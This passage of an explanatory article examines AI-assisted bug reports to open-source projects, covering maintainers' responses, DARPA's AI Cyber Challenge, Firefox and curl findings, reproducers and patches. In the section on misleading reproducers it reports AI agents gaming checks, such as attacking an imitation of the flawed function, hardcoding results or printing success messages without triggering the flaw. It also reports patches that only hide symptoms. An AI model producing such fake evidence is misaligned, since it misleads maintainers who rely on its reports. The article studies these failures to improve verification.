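The evidence for reproduction is fairly good, though imprecise, because only about 265 AI-assisted reports mentioned this kind of help. The evidence that diagnosis and writing differ is much weaker. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains that one result can pass a significance test and another fail it even though the gap between them may be due to chance. That applies to diagnosis and writing here. A rough calculation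 from the published intervals, treating the estimates as independent, suggests that if there were no real difference between the two, the chance of seeing a gap this large would be about one in seven. For reproduction and writing, the chance is about one in 25.

The statistical model also held completeness constant. If AI makes a report more complete, and that makes it easier for maintainers to confirm a real bug, the benefit counts toward completeness instead of help with writing. So the 1.05 doesn't show that help with writing is useless.

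These figures don't show that AI help made a report valid. People who ask a model to reproduce a failure have usually seen one, and they may never send the report if the attempt fails, so the reports that mention a reproduction have already passed a test. Maintainers can still use the mention of a reproduction to decide which reports to read first. But if they required a reproducer with every report, some people would attach reproducers they had never run, and the odds ratio might shrink.

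The labels are a further source of doubt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to redo labeling tasks from published social science. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70 percent near the significance threshold. In the bug report study, the corrected p-values for reproduction and diagnosis (0.026 and 0.024) are fairly close to the 0.05 threshold, and the one for help with fixes (0.052) is just above it.

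Liu and colleagues took more care than many by having a second model relabel everything and three people settle the disagreements. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not those that both make. Human labels have problems too. When two people sorted research papers by topic for *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), they agreed on 66 percent, and a model agreed with each of them at least as often. But Baumann and colleagues found that wrong conclusions were no less likely on tasks where people agree. The large differences in the study can hold despite a lot of mislabeling, but the small ones may not.

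The way people found a bug was more clearly linked to the report's validity than most kinds of AI help were. Compared with reports of problems met during normal use, reports from reading source code had 2.82 times the odds of being valid, and reports from fuzzing had 2.78 times the odds. Reports from static analyzers, whose warnings developers often abandon, had no significant advantage.

Reports with missing information were less likely to be valid, as the developers in 2008 would have expected, but the ranking of which omissions mattered most had changed. Leaving out the affected component was most strongly linked to lower validity (0.67), ahead of leaving out the steps to reproduce (0.83). Bettenburg and colleagues had found that developers hardly valued being told the component, and that reporters often couldn't identify it. Perhaps naming it helps little in fixing a bug but suggests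 that the reporter understands the code. These links come almost entirely from reports with no known AI involvement, which made up 98 percent of those with a verdict. A model can name a component as easily as it can write a summary, so naming one may be a less reliable sign of understanding in AI-written reports.

### Replies and silence

Maintainers treated the two main kinds of AI report differently. Liu and colleagues counted the visible actions in maintainers' replies over the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test, examining the code or proposing a fix. Reports without known AI involvement received two actions on average. AI-assisted reports received 0.46 more than comparable reports, while AI-discovered reports received 0.93 fewer. About half of the extra work on AI-assisted reports was testing the claim.

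The extra work on AI-assisted reports could be a burden or a sign of interest, since maintainers also do more with a promising report. Some of it was probably unnecessary. Maintainers asked for more information even though these reports were more complete, and Liu and colleagues think the maintainers were trying to separate what the reporter had seen from speculation generated by the model. The study counts actions rather than hours, so it can't show how much time either kind of report took. It records no work when a maintainer spends an evening on a report but never replies.

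Fewer than a fifth of the AI-discovered reports received a reply in the first month. Of the 160 closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments at all. If the undecided reports were valid as often as the decided ones, about 170 real bugs went unconfirmed. That estimate is probably too high, because maintainers are likely to answer the most convincing reports first, and they may have fixed some bugs without saying so. Some of the reports may also have come from maintainers scanning their own code, who had no reason to reply.

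Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the silence. A bug found by reading code may never have affected a user, and there may be nobody to answer questions about it. A third possible explanation comes from the 2008 survey, in which one developer told Bettenburg and colleagues that when reporters had tracked down the faulty code, "I should at least put in the amount of effort that they did". A maintainer who thinks the sender spent thirty seconds on a report is unlikely to feel that obligation.

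When maintainers examined material that was openly AI-made, they often found it wrong. The samples are small, with 34 reproducers, 148 technical claims and 83 proposed fixes. Maintainers rejected 8 of the reproducers, or 24 percent, compared with 5 percent of other reproducers. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 40 percent, but even 12 percent is more than double the rate for other reproducers. Maintainers used 13 of the AI-made reproducers, a somewhat higher share than for others, and asked for more information about the remaining 13.

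The origin made less difference for claims and fixes. Maintainers rejected 59 percent of the AI-made claims and 55 percent of the others, a statistically significant difference. They rejected 54 percent of the AI-made fixes and 50 percent of the others, which was not a significant difference. The rates are high partly because a correction counts as a rejection. Even when maintainers confirmed the bug, they rejected or corrected about a third of the claims and fixes. A reporter can therefore be right that a bug exists but wrong about its cause, and a maintainer who trusts the explanation because the bug is real may fix the wrong thing.

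Maintainers are also starting to use AI to answer reports. The share of their replies with known AI involvement rose from 0.07 percent in 2024 to 3.4 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Bots wrote about two thirds of these replies over the whole study, and five projects accounted for most of them in 2026. AI was most often used to examine code and recommend fixes, and less often to ask reporters for missing details. Human maintainers used AI more often when the report was AI-assisted, so in some discussions each side used a model to investigate the same bug. These figures again miss anyone who didn't mention using AI.

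### The researchers' own 53 reports

Liu and colleagues tested their advice by reporting 53 bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report included the tested version, the affected component, a small input that caused the failure, the commands to run and the resulting stack trace. Before sending each report, they reran the input on the latest version, and internal reviewers checked that the test wasn't misusing the software. A named person answered questions afterwards. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports and rejected 2, and the other 14 had no clear verdict when the paper came out.

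The paper compares this 70 percent acceptance rate with 26 percent for the AI-discovered reports in its data. The comparison is unfair because only about 4 percent of those reports came from fuzzing, which supplies a failing input from the start, while half came from reading code. All the fuzzing reports in the study, with or without AI, are a closer match. Maintainers confirmed 73 percent of the fuzzing reports they ruled on, compared with 95 percent of the researchers' own.

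That gap is too large to be chance, and careful screening is a likely reason. But the researchers also chose which projects to report to, and had no comparison group of unscreened reports. They don't say how many candidates they threw out or how many hours the reviewers spent, so another team can't tell how much work it would take to match their success rate. Two reports were rejected despite the screening. One described a weakness that the maintainers did not think worth fixing, and the other described a failure that appeared only when a sanitizer was switched on.

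## Reproducers, tests and patches: evidence the reader can run

Running a program is usually the quickest way to check a claim about it, as long as the reader knows what the run can prove. Liu and colleagues' own 53 reports held up well partly because maintainers could run the evidence. However, maintainers in the same study rejected about a quarter of the reproducers that were openly AI-made.

### One bug and its evidence

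The first of the two invented image libraries sets aside 256 bytes for a caption, then copies in as many bytes as the file specifies. Suppose a fuzzer finds this bug with a two-megabyte photo that has a 4,000-byte caption. The photo crashes the program, but any of its two million bytes could be responsible. Minimizing the input means deleting pieces of it, running the program after each deletion, and restoring any piece whose removal stops the crash. This removes the pixels, then the color table, then most of the caption. The remaining 267-byte file has an 8-byte header, a 2-byte length and a 257-byte caption.

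A maintainer can guess the mistake from the minimized file before opening the code, because a caption of 256 bytes loads normally and one of 257 causes a crash. Minimizing also makes duplicates easier to spot, since very different photos that trigger the same flaw tend to shrink to similar files. But a minimizer that checks only whether the program still crashes may produce a file that triggers a different bug from the original.

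The file is of little use without the version, the build and the command:

```
git checkout v2.3
clang -g -fsanitize=address showpic.c picture.c caption.c -o showpic
./showpic long-caption.pic
```

The first line selects version 2.3 of the library. The second builds a small viewer with AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for detecting memory errors, and the third opens the file. With these lines, the maintainer doesn't have to guess the setup, which can take longer than running the test. They don't show whether anybody uses the library in that configuration.

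Published reproducers often lack details that readers need to use them. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) describes two for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, that omitted the platform, the steps and any way to tell whether the attack had worked. Language models can fill some of these gaps. Using them along with other tools, the researchers reproduced nine vulnerabilities after initial attempts had failed. Many security advisories have no reproducer at all. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample that roughly half lack a working one, so developers who read those advisories can't tell whether the flaw is exploitable in their own systems.

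Running the three commands prints something like this, in shortened form:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 257
    in read_caption   caption.c:40
    in load_picture   picture.c:88
0 bytes after 256-byte region
    allocated in read_caption   caption.c:39
```

The program tried to write 257 bytes into a space of 256, at line 40 of caption.c. Without a sanitizer, one extra byte might cause no visible failure. The sanitizer's output helps a maintainer find the cause faster and gives a first hint of severity, since writing outside a buffer is generally worse than reading outside it. It does not show whether an attacker can get such a file to the library, or can do anything worse than crash it. A maintainer who reads the output in the report without running the commands knows only what the reporter claims.

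A regression test turns the failing input into a check that the project runs after every later change. For this bug, the test would open the 267-byte file and check that the library rejects it with an error. It fails on the current code and passes once somebody fixes the flaw. A good report adds a second test, which loads a 256-byte caption and checks that all of it comes back. That test passes before and after a good fix, but fails if the fix is too strict. Tests shorten the work of checking a fix. Writing them also requires the reporter to state what the program should have done, though the maintainer may disagree, perhaps because the format allows captions of any length.

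The patch itself could be two lines, marked here with plus signs:

```
+    if (length > 256)
+        return CAPTION_TOO_LONG;
     caption = malloc(256);
     memcpy(caption, input, length);
```

The new lines reject an oversized caption before the library reserves memory for it. A patch shows where the reporter thinks the fault lies and can save the maintainer from writing a fix, but it doesn't prove that the fix is right. Enlarging the buffer to 4,096 bytes would also stop this file from crashing the program, and would pass a test that checked only for a crash, but a 5,000-byte caption would still crash the program.

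### A contest that scored evidence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a contest around evidence of this kind. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the finals, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list what a system could submit:

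| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a static analyzer's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organizers based the weights on how much developer time a correct submission would save or a wrong one would waste. An immediate submission earned twice as much as a last-minute one. In the semifinal, a team needed its own triggering input to earn points for a patch. In the finals, the organizers tested each patch against the inputs from all seven teams, which made an incomplete fix much easier to catch. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers also checked the patches by hand afterwards.

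The organizers multiplied each team's points on a challenge by a factor that depended on r, the share of its submissions that were correct. A team lost almost nothing at 90 percent accuracy, 6 percent of its points at 50 percent, and 13 percent at 40 percent, which fits a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, describes the effect of false submissions as significant, but maintainers would be much less forgiving of a team that was wrong half the time. Theori, a company that got only about 20 of its 63 patches right, lost 7 percent overall, just enough to drop it from second place to third and cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

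Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws and 12 patches. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important software, where they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

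The systems also submitted many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the teams submitted 202 patches, not counting duplicates, and got about 99 right. Two teams submitted most of the bad ones. The other five got 65 of 79 right, or 82 percent.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful input, patch, verdict or bundle, and gives total spending as $359,000. These two figures imply about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' accuracy table implies only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates or left out some of the computing costs. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and produced 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch if all the spending is attributed to patches. All these figures cover only computing and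 model fees, not the labor of building the systems or checking the patches.

Runnable evidence was less helpful for rejecting false claims. The organizers gave the systems 13 static analyzer warnings to assess, 5 of which were false. Three teams built systems that could confirm a warning, mostly by matching it to an input that had caused a crash, but never submitted a verdict of "incorrect". Failing to find a matching input does little to show that a warning is false. Team Atlanta's system also matched inputs to two of the false warnings.

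Running the evidence can also fail to reveal a real flaw. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid inputs. The organizers ran an input 100 times by default. Another flaw was an arithmetic error that AddressSanitizer does not detect, and only one team handled it correctly. A maintainer who runs a reproducer once and sees nothing should hesitate before calling the report false.

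### The Firefox reports

Anthropic checked its first Firefox finding more thoroughly than most reporters would. After Claude flagged a memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine, a researcher confirmed it on the latest Firefox release in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer), and two colleagues confirmed it again. They sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. Once Mozilla asked for the rest in bulk, people no longer checked every finding, which made the attached evidence much more important. According to Anthropic, the Firefox team said minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches were key to trusting the 112 reports.

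An input that crashes a browser is still far from a working attack. Anthropic had Claude try to turn the reported flaws into attacks that could read and write a file on the victim's computer. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, it succeeded with only two flaws, and only in a test environment without some of Firefox's usual protections. For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues give the cost of proving impact its own term in their formula. If Mozilla had demanded a working attack with each report, it would have missed most of the 22 vulnerabilities.

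Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing equipment. In the post that Willison quoted, Grinstead, Holler and Braun of Mozilla write that earlier attempts, which used models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, produced too many false positives to be practical. They say the new system worked because the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, so it can drop any it can't reproduce. Each job searches one file on its own temporary virtual machine, and the rest of the system removes duplicates and tracks the bugs until engineers have fixed them.

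This system, using Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 of the bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Fuzzers had missed one of these bugs for years. A very small test case triggered it by building a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a counter in the page layout code.

Mozilla usually bases a bug's severity rating on the sanitizer's output. If the output shows that the program used memory it had already released, or accessed memory outside a buffer, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the bug. This probably overrates some bugs, but it saves engineers from building an attack for each one. curl, with far fewer people, has started rejecting unlikely problems instead.

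Mozilla's post doesn't give the number of suspicions the system dropped or the number of false reports that reached engineers, so the 271 fixes can't be used to calculate the system's precision. Even with good evidence, the fixes required a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

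### How a reproducer can mislead

The crudest fake is invented program output, like the fake debugger session that curl received. A maintainer can expose it by running the commands. Fakery inside the reproducer is harder to notice because the reproducer appears to work when the maintainer runs it.

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs of concept for known flaws in Java software, then examined the ones that seemed to succeed without reaching the flawed code. Some agents had written an imitation of the flawed function and attacked that. Others had hardcoded the expected result. One program checked for a file that a successful attack would create, but printed a success message even if the file was missing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that must keep trying until a success message appears will sometimes find an easier way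 to produce the message than exploiting the flaw.

Even genuine sanitizer output can be misleading if the test misuses the software. Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a small program that passes test inputs to the library's functions. A harness for the second image library might call the copying function directly, bypassing the 200-byte limit. AddressSanitizer would then report a real overflow that no image file could cause.

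*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes offering AI-written harnesses and bug reports to the maintainers of 50 projects. The maintainers' main worry was false reports caused by faulty harnesses. They had already received many of these, with convincing sanitizer output. Under the paper's four principles, a harness should have no bugs of its own, call functions in a valid order with valid values, use the library's public functions, and test code that an attacker could plausibly reach.

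AI-written harnesses often misuse the library they test. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 true crashes and 43 false ones. *MASFuzzer* (2026) reports 43 distinct crashes, 27 of which came from misuse. In 17 of those 27, the harness violated the library's documentation. The other 10 are less clear, because projects disagree about what counts as misuse. For example, the developers of libtiff, an image library, consider it valuable to add a check when a null pointer causes a crash, while the developers of libass, which displays subtitles, consider avoiding null pointers the caller's responsibility.

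*FuzzAgent* (2026) reduces false crashes by having an AI agent look up the library's rules before it accepts a crash. About 20 percent of the crashes it accepts are false, compared with 94 to more than 99 percent for three earlier tools. The researchers themselves caught 20 errors, and in 12 of these the agent had failed to find a rule in the documentation. A newer model corrected 14 of the 20. Better models will help less with rules that the maintainers have not written down.

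Some crashes occur only in a special build, as one reported by Liu and colleagues did. Sanitizers use extra memory and add checks, so a program can run out of memory or stop at a check in the test build but work normally for users. The maintainer can check this by repeating the run on an ordinary build, but a run without a crash doesn't rule out a memory error, because an ordinary build may happen not to crash when a real overflow occurs.

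Changing the program is legitimate if the changes represent something an attacker could do. Firefox runs web pages in a restricted process, called a sandbox, to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. To find ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla lets the model rewrite only the browser code that runs inside that process, because the test simulates an attacker who already controls it. A crash would prove nothing if the model had rewritten code outside the sandbox.

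A reproducer may also trigger a real failure that has nothing to do with the claimed flaw. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited a public collection of 102 AI-made attempts to reproduce known vulnerabilities. In 58 of them, the script contained a different vulnerability identifier from the one on its folder. Another script, meant to demonstrate a flaw in how OpenSSL handles a malformed message, included the comment "simulate vulnerability" and passed an empty value straight to an OpenSSL function. That call crashes every version, including the patched one.

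All of this requires running a stranger's code, which is risky. A script can copy a maintainer's passwords while printing what looks like a real crash. A picture is safer than a script, but if the reporter is right, it triggers a memory error in the program that opens it. Chen ran each reproducer in a container, an isolated environment with no special privileges, no access to the host computer's network, and limits on memory and running time. Companies do this routinely, but a volunteer may have to set up a container first, which is another reason to prefer a 267-byte file and three readable commands to a long script.

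### How often AI-made reproducers are wrong

Chen's most useful check was to run each reproducer on a version of the software with the flaw fixed. An alarm that also appears there isn't evidence of that flaw. Of 30 reproducers that had raised an alarm on the vulnerable version and could be checked this way, 20 raised it on the fixed version too. Chen also tried harmless inputs with 19 of the reproducers, and 7 still raised the alarm. Only two reproducers in the collection are known to have passed every check, partly because Chen did not apply every check to every case.

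These numbers come from too few cases, all in one collection, to give a general error rate. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from 49 to 81 percent on the fixed-version check. Some of the supposedly fixed versions also came from outdated package sources that had never received the fix, so the alarm was bound to appear again. Even so, the scripts' success messages were clearly a poor guide. Seventeen scripts printed a success message, but in 11 of those cases the alarm also appeared on the fixed version. The scripts also missed some real successes. In one test of the Log4j flaw, the attack worked, but the script reported failure because it checked for a file that nothing had created.

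Gezgin and colleagues checked proofs of concept by recording which lines of code each one executed. Their agents tried to demonstrate 20 known Java flaws in 338 runs, and 116 runs produced a proof of concept that ran, printed a success message and met the system's other checks. Only 65 of these reached the faulty function, so 44 percent of the apparent successes were wrong. Even the 65 may not demonstrate the flaw, because a program can reach a faulty function without doing anything harmful there.

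Apparent successes were wrong less often when the automatic check was stricter. In the runs where a proof only had to finish and print a success message, 52 of 60 appeared to succeed, but 30 of those 52 never reached the flaw. In the other runs, the agents also received a suspected path through the code and had to reach the end of it. Fewer of these runs appeared to succeed, 64 of 278, and 21 of those 64 were wrong. The agents' instructions changed along with the check, so we can't credit the improvement to the check alone.

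Both studies tested work by models from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on findings from Claude Mythos Preview that the model itself rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these findings and confirmed 90.6 percent as real. That figure measures only whether the flaws exist, and the assessors may have had to repair some of the reproducers.

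A maintainer who receives a report of a new flaw usually has no fixed version to compare against, but a proposed patch can supply one. The reproducer should trigger the failure in the original program, stop triggering it with the patch applied, and trigger it again with the patch removed. A reproducer that attacks its own imitation of the code won't pass this test, because patching the real code doesn't affect it. One that misuses a function could still pass, because a patch can add a check against the misuse. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied this test to 23 AI-written patches, with a median of eight changed lines, and all 23 passed. Only 11 of them were for an independent project, and the paper claims only that the patches block the demonstrated failure.

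### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

A single damaging file can prove a bug report. Someone who submits a patch makes a much stronger claim, that no input can do that damage to the new version and that the program still handles every legitimate input as it should. Passing tests can't prove this claim, however many there are, though a single file can refute it.

A bad patch for the caption bug might cut every long caption to 256 bytes without warning. The crash would disappear, and a test suite without long captions would pass, but users would lose text. Another bad patch might fix the caption code but leave the same mistake in the function that reads the photographer's name.

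Zhang and colleagues found mistakes of both kinds when they gave two AI agents the contest's 63 planted flaws, along with the triggering inputs and crash reports. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and a simpler agent from the winning team. Two experts reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests. Some patches hid a symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat without fixing its cause. One fixed the code that called a faulty memory function, but not the function itself. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and one introduced a memory leak.

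*CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a similar review of patches written by a specialized repair system. The table shows how often reviewers rejected patches that had passed the automatic checks.

| Patches by | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Zhang and colleagues) | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| Simpler agent (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 | 26 (46%) |
| *CodeMechanic* | 51 | 17 (33%) |

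The rates are not directly comparable, because the flaws and the standards differed. *CodeMechanic*'s reviewers accepted a patch that stopped the reported failure without breaking the program, even if it left related problems unfixed. Only 17 of its 51 patches did the same thing as the developers' fix. Chen cites another benchmark, PVBench, in which more than 40 percent of patches that passed basic tests failed stricter ones. Zhang and colleagues used a model from early 2025, so current models may do better on the same flaws.

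Reviewers of a third repair system, described in *ContraFix* (2026), found 77 patches that passed a benchmark's checks but were wrong. Forty-four were incomplete or stopped only the input used in the test, and 33 broke legitimate behavior. One of those 33 blocked an attack through message headers but also rejected headers that ran over several lines, which the format allows. *ContraFix* recommends testing patches with unusual but legal inputs as well as malicious ones. The 256-byte caption is such a test for the image library.

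A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability, and *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that current benchmarks offer few ways to measure this. Fuzzing the patched program may help. Shellphish, one of the contest's finalists, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, and all 11 of its patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular flaws Shellphish patched also contributed. Fuzzing mainly finds crashes, though, so it wouldn't have detected the wrong colors.

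### Does a proposed fix save time?

Suppose a maintainer needs W hours to write a fix and R hours to review a proposed one, and a share q of proposed fixes is usable. Reviewing first takes R hours, plus another W if the fix is bad, for an average of R + (1 − q)W. This is less than W only if R < qW. If writing a fix takes three hours and two thirds of proposed fixes are usable, reviewing one saves time on average only if it takes less than two hours.

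This may explain why Mozilla and curl had such different experiences. Many Firefox bugs involve several processes or parts of the browser, so W is large and even an imperfect patch can save hours of searching. At curl, deciding whether something is a vulnerability takes far longer than fixing it, so a patch helps with the quicker part of the work.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes a bad fix, which may take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 in model fees to generate Claude Code's patches for the contest flaws, and reviewing them took a person-week. For 53 flaws, a 40-hour week allows about 45 minutes each. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed, the review cost about 24 times as much as the patches. A reviewer can read a short patch quickly but also has to think of the second function it should have changed. Such omissions are probably as hard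 for people to spot as they were for the language models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

Anthropic recommends that maintainers review AI-written patches as strictly as those from any other outside contributor, and regards passing the reproducer and the existing tests as only the minimum for a plausible patch. As of its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, serious bugs found by Mythos Preview were taking two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 that the company had disclosed, though many of the disclosures were recent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A usable patch would help them, but one that needs a complete rewrite only gives them more work. In that case the regression test may be the most useful part of the package, because the maintainer can discard the patch and still use the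 test to check their own fix.

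## Written arguments: reachability, threat models and severity

A crash on a maintainer's own machine proves that the program can fail, but not that an attacker can cause the failure, that the project promised to prevent it, or that it would do much harm. Those points depend on how people use the software and what its developers meant it to protect, so the reporter has to argue them in writing and the maintainer has to judge the argument.

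Under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, a flaw that only lets a malicious server crash curl is probably not a vulnerability. Such a server can already cause trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and the project expects applications to survive an ordinary crash. The project also excludes small memory leaks, because long-running programs already have to cope with growing memory use. It excludes attacks that depend on tricking a user into running a curl command, because the attacker could have picked a far more destructive command. A reporter could attach a working reproducer for any of these and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability.

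Projects differ on whether a hang counts as a security problem. The curl team doesn't usually treat a transfer that never ends as one, because transfers can stall for many innocent reasons. But Anthropic's public dashboard of its models' findings (2026) lists a medium-severity CVE for a flaw that traps dnsmasq in an endless loop. Dnsmasq looks up internet addresses for other devices on a network, so when it hangs, all of those devices may lose the ability to find websites.

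### A flaw that never crashes

Some serious flaws produce no crash at all. Suppose the invented photo-sharing site gives every picture a number and lets users mark pictures as private. This function handles downloads:

```
def download(user, photo_number):
    require_login(user)
    return load_photo(photo_number)
```

The function checks that the user has logged in, but not that the photo belongs to them. If Ana requests Ben's private photo by its number, the server sends it to her. Programmers call this an access-control error. A sanitizer has nothing to detect, because the program ran exactly as written.

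A maintainer can confirm in a minute, using two test accounts, that the function sends one member's private photo to another. But the test doesn't show that this is wrong. The same function would be correct on a site where every member may see every photo. It is a vulnerability here because only the owner is supposed to be able to open a private photo, a rule that appears in the site's documentation but not in its code.

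Claude has found real flaws of this kind. In Gitea, a program for hosting code, a key for one repository could expose data from others. In Temporal, which coordinates long-running jobs, users in one section of a shared system could alter or delete jobs in another. Anthropic's dashboard lists the Gitea flaw as medium severity and the Temporal flaw as low. The low rating may be reasonable if the sections separate teams within one company, but much less so if they separate competing customers.

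### What a reporter can attach

A good written case consists of statements that the maintainer can check one at a time. For the photo site, it could be this short:

```
Claim:         Any logged-in user can download another user's private photo.
Path:          photo number in web address -> routes.py:31 -> photos.py:58
Code:          photos.py:57 checks for a login. Nothing checks the owner.
Promise:       privacy.md: "Only the owner can open a private photo."
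Threat model:  Section 2 lists other registered users as possible attackers.
Versions:      1.4 and 1.5. Version 1.3 still checked the owner.
Not verified:  Whether the recommended web server setup blocks the request.
```

The path is the evidence for reachability. The maintainer opens each line and confirms that it passes the attacker's value to the next. One wrong step breaks the path, so maintainers should be more suspicious of long paths. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, an eight-step path is right only 66 percent of the time. It makes sense to start where a programmer would normally have put a check, such as the code in the image library that first reads the caption's length.

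The start of the path needs checking too, because the reporter may be wrong about who controls the input. The maintainers of a library can't see every program that uses it, so a reporter should name at least one that uses it to process files from strangers. Developers of those programs can automate part of this check. CNCF mentions govulncheck, a tool that helps determine whether a program uses the vulnerable part of a library.

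Quoted code and documentation are the quickest items to check, because searching for the exact words in the current version takes less than a minute. A genuine quotation can still mislead if it stops one line too early, so the maintainer should also read the surrounding text. A claim such as "nothing checks the owner" is harder to confirm, because the check could be somewhere the reporter didn't look. The path limits the search to the code that handles the request.

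To check a report against the threat model, the maintainer reads the clause the reporter cites and then the exclusions, which the reporter has less reason to mention. For example, curl will probably reject a flaw that appears only when an application uses the library in an undocumented way, though its maintainers accept that people can disagree about what the documentation means. The maintainers give a reason for most exclusions, which helps reporters judge cases the list doesn't cover. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up* asks reporters to use the project's own threat model rather than generic vulnerability patterns. A download function with no ownership check matches such a pattern, but it works as intended on a public gallery.

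This evidence is available only if the project has written a threat model. CNCF advises maintainers to list in it the kinds of bug that people often report but that aren't vulnerabilities. It asks reporters to give the threat model to their scanners and, if they think a clause is wrong, to start a discussion instead of filing a report that contradicts it.

To check the affected versions, the maintainer opens the same function in the oldest version listed and in the one before it. The result can decide whether the report is accepted. The curl project, for example, doesn't treat flaws in unreleased code as vulnerabilities, and it closes low- and medium-severity reports that affect only releases more than three years old.

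A list of what the reporter did not verify shows the maintainer where to start checking. It is hard to confirm that the list is complete, but the maintainer can pick a claim that isn't on it and ask how the reporter tested it. Reporters have a reason to leave doubts out. For example, CNCF asks them to state clearly when a flaw seems minor or may not be exploitable, but tells them not to expect fast action on such reports.

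Spot-checking works best when the maintainer chooses which statements to check. If a report contains ten checkable statements and two are false, checking three at random finds at least one false one only 53 percent of the time. But the claim about the photo site fails if the report is wrong about either the quoted promise or the missing ownership check, so the maintainer learns more from checking those two than from checking three others.

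### What curl made of Claude's findings

In May 2026, somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the project the results, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours, curl's security team agreed with one and rated it low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation for programmers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

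According to the scan's notes on its method, the AI had rechecked every candidate by rereading the source code. Rereading can confirm what the code does, but not whether the project has already documented that behavior as a limitation. The scan also reported bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs in all, praised the explanations and saw barely any false positives. The model was therefore much better at finding bugs than at deciding which were vulnerabilities.

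Most of the 45 findings that curl received from Anthropic's OSS Scanner in November were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one finding as medium and the other 44 as low, and the curl team lowered the medium one to low. Claude and the maintainers therefore nearly agreed that nothing in the batch was serious, but they disagreed about whether most of the findings should have a severity rating at all. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities."

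*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Separating a low-severity vulnerability from an ordinary bug is often harder. It takes more judgment, and the verdicts are open to argument. The project labels each report publicly, and in *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) offers to reconsider a rejection if somebody makes a convincing case.

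VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has criticized Anthropic's claims for months, published an earlier count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On November 9, it found that curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. The final count was five, one fewer, so either the team changed its mind about at least one finding or the two counts used different methods.

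VulnCheck used the rejections to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings reviewed by outside security firms were true positives. But Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if it falls outside the project's threat model, is in code that attackers can't typically reach, or duplicates an earlier report. By that standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings (91 percent) were true positives, compared with only five by curl's standard. The curl findings don't show whether the outside firms were accurate, though, because curl had opted in to reports without human review.

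Anthropic describes its true-positive rate as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear. But a patch doesn't prove that a bug was a security vulnerability, since curl also fixes ordinary bugs.

### Disagreements about severity

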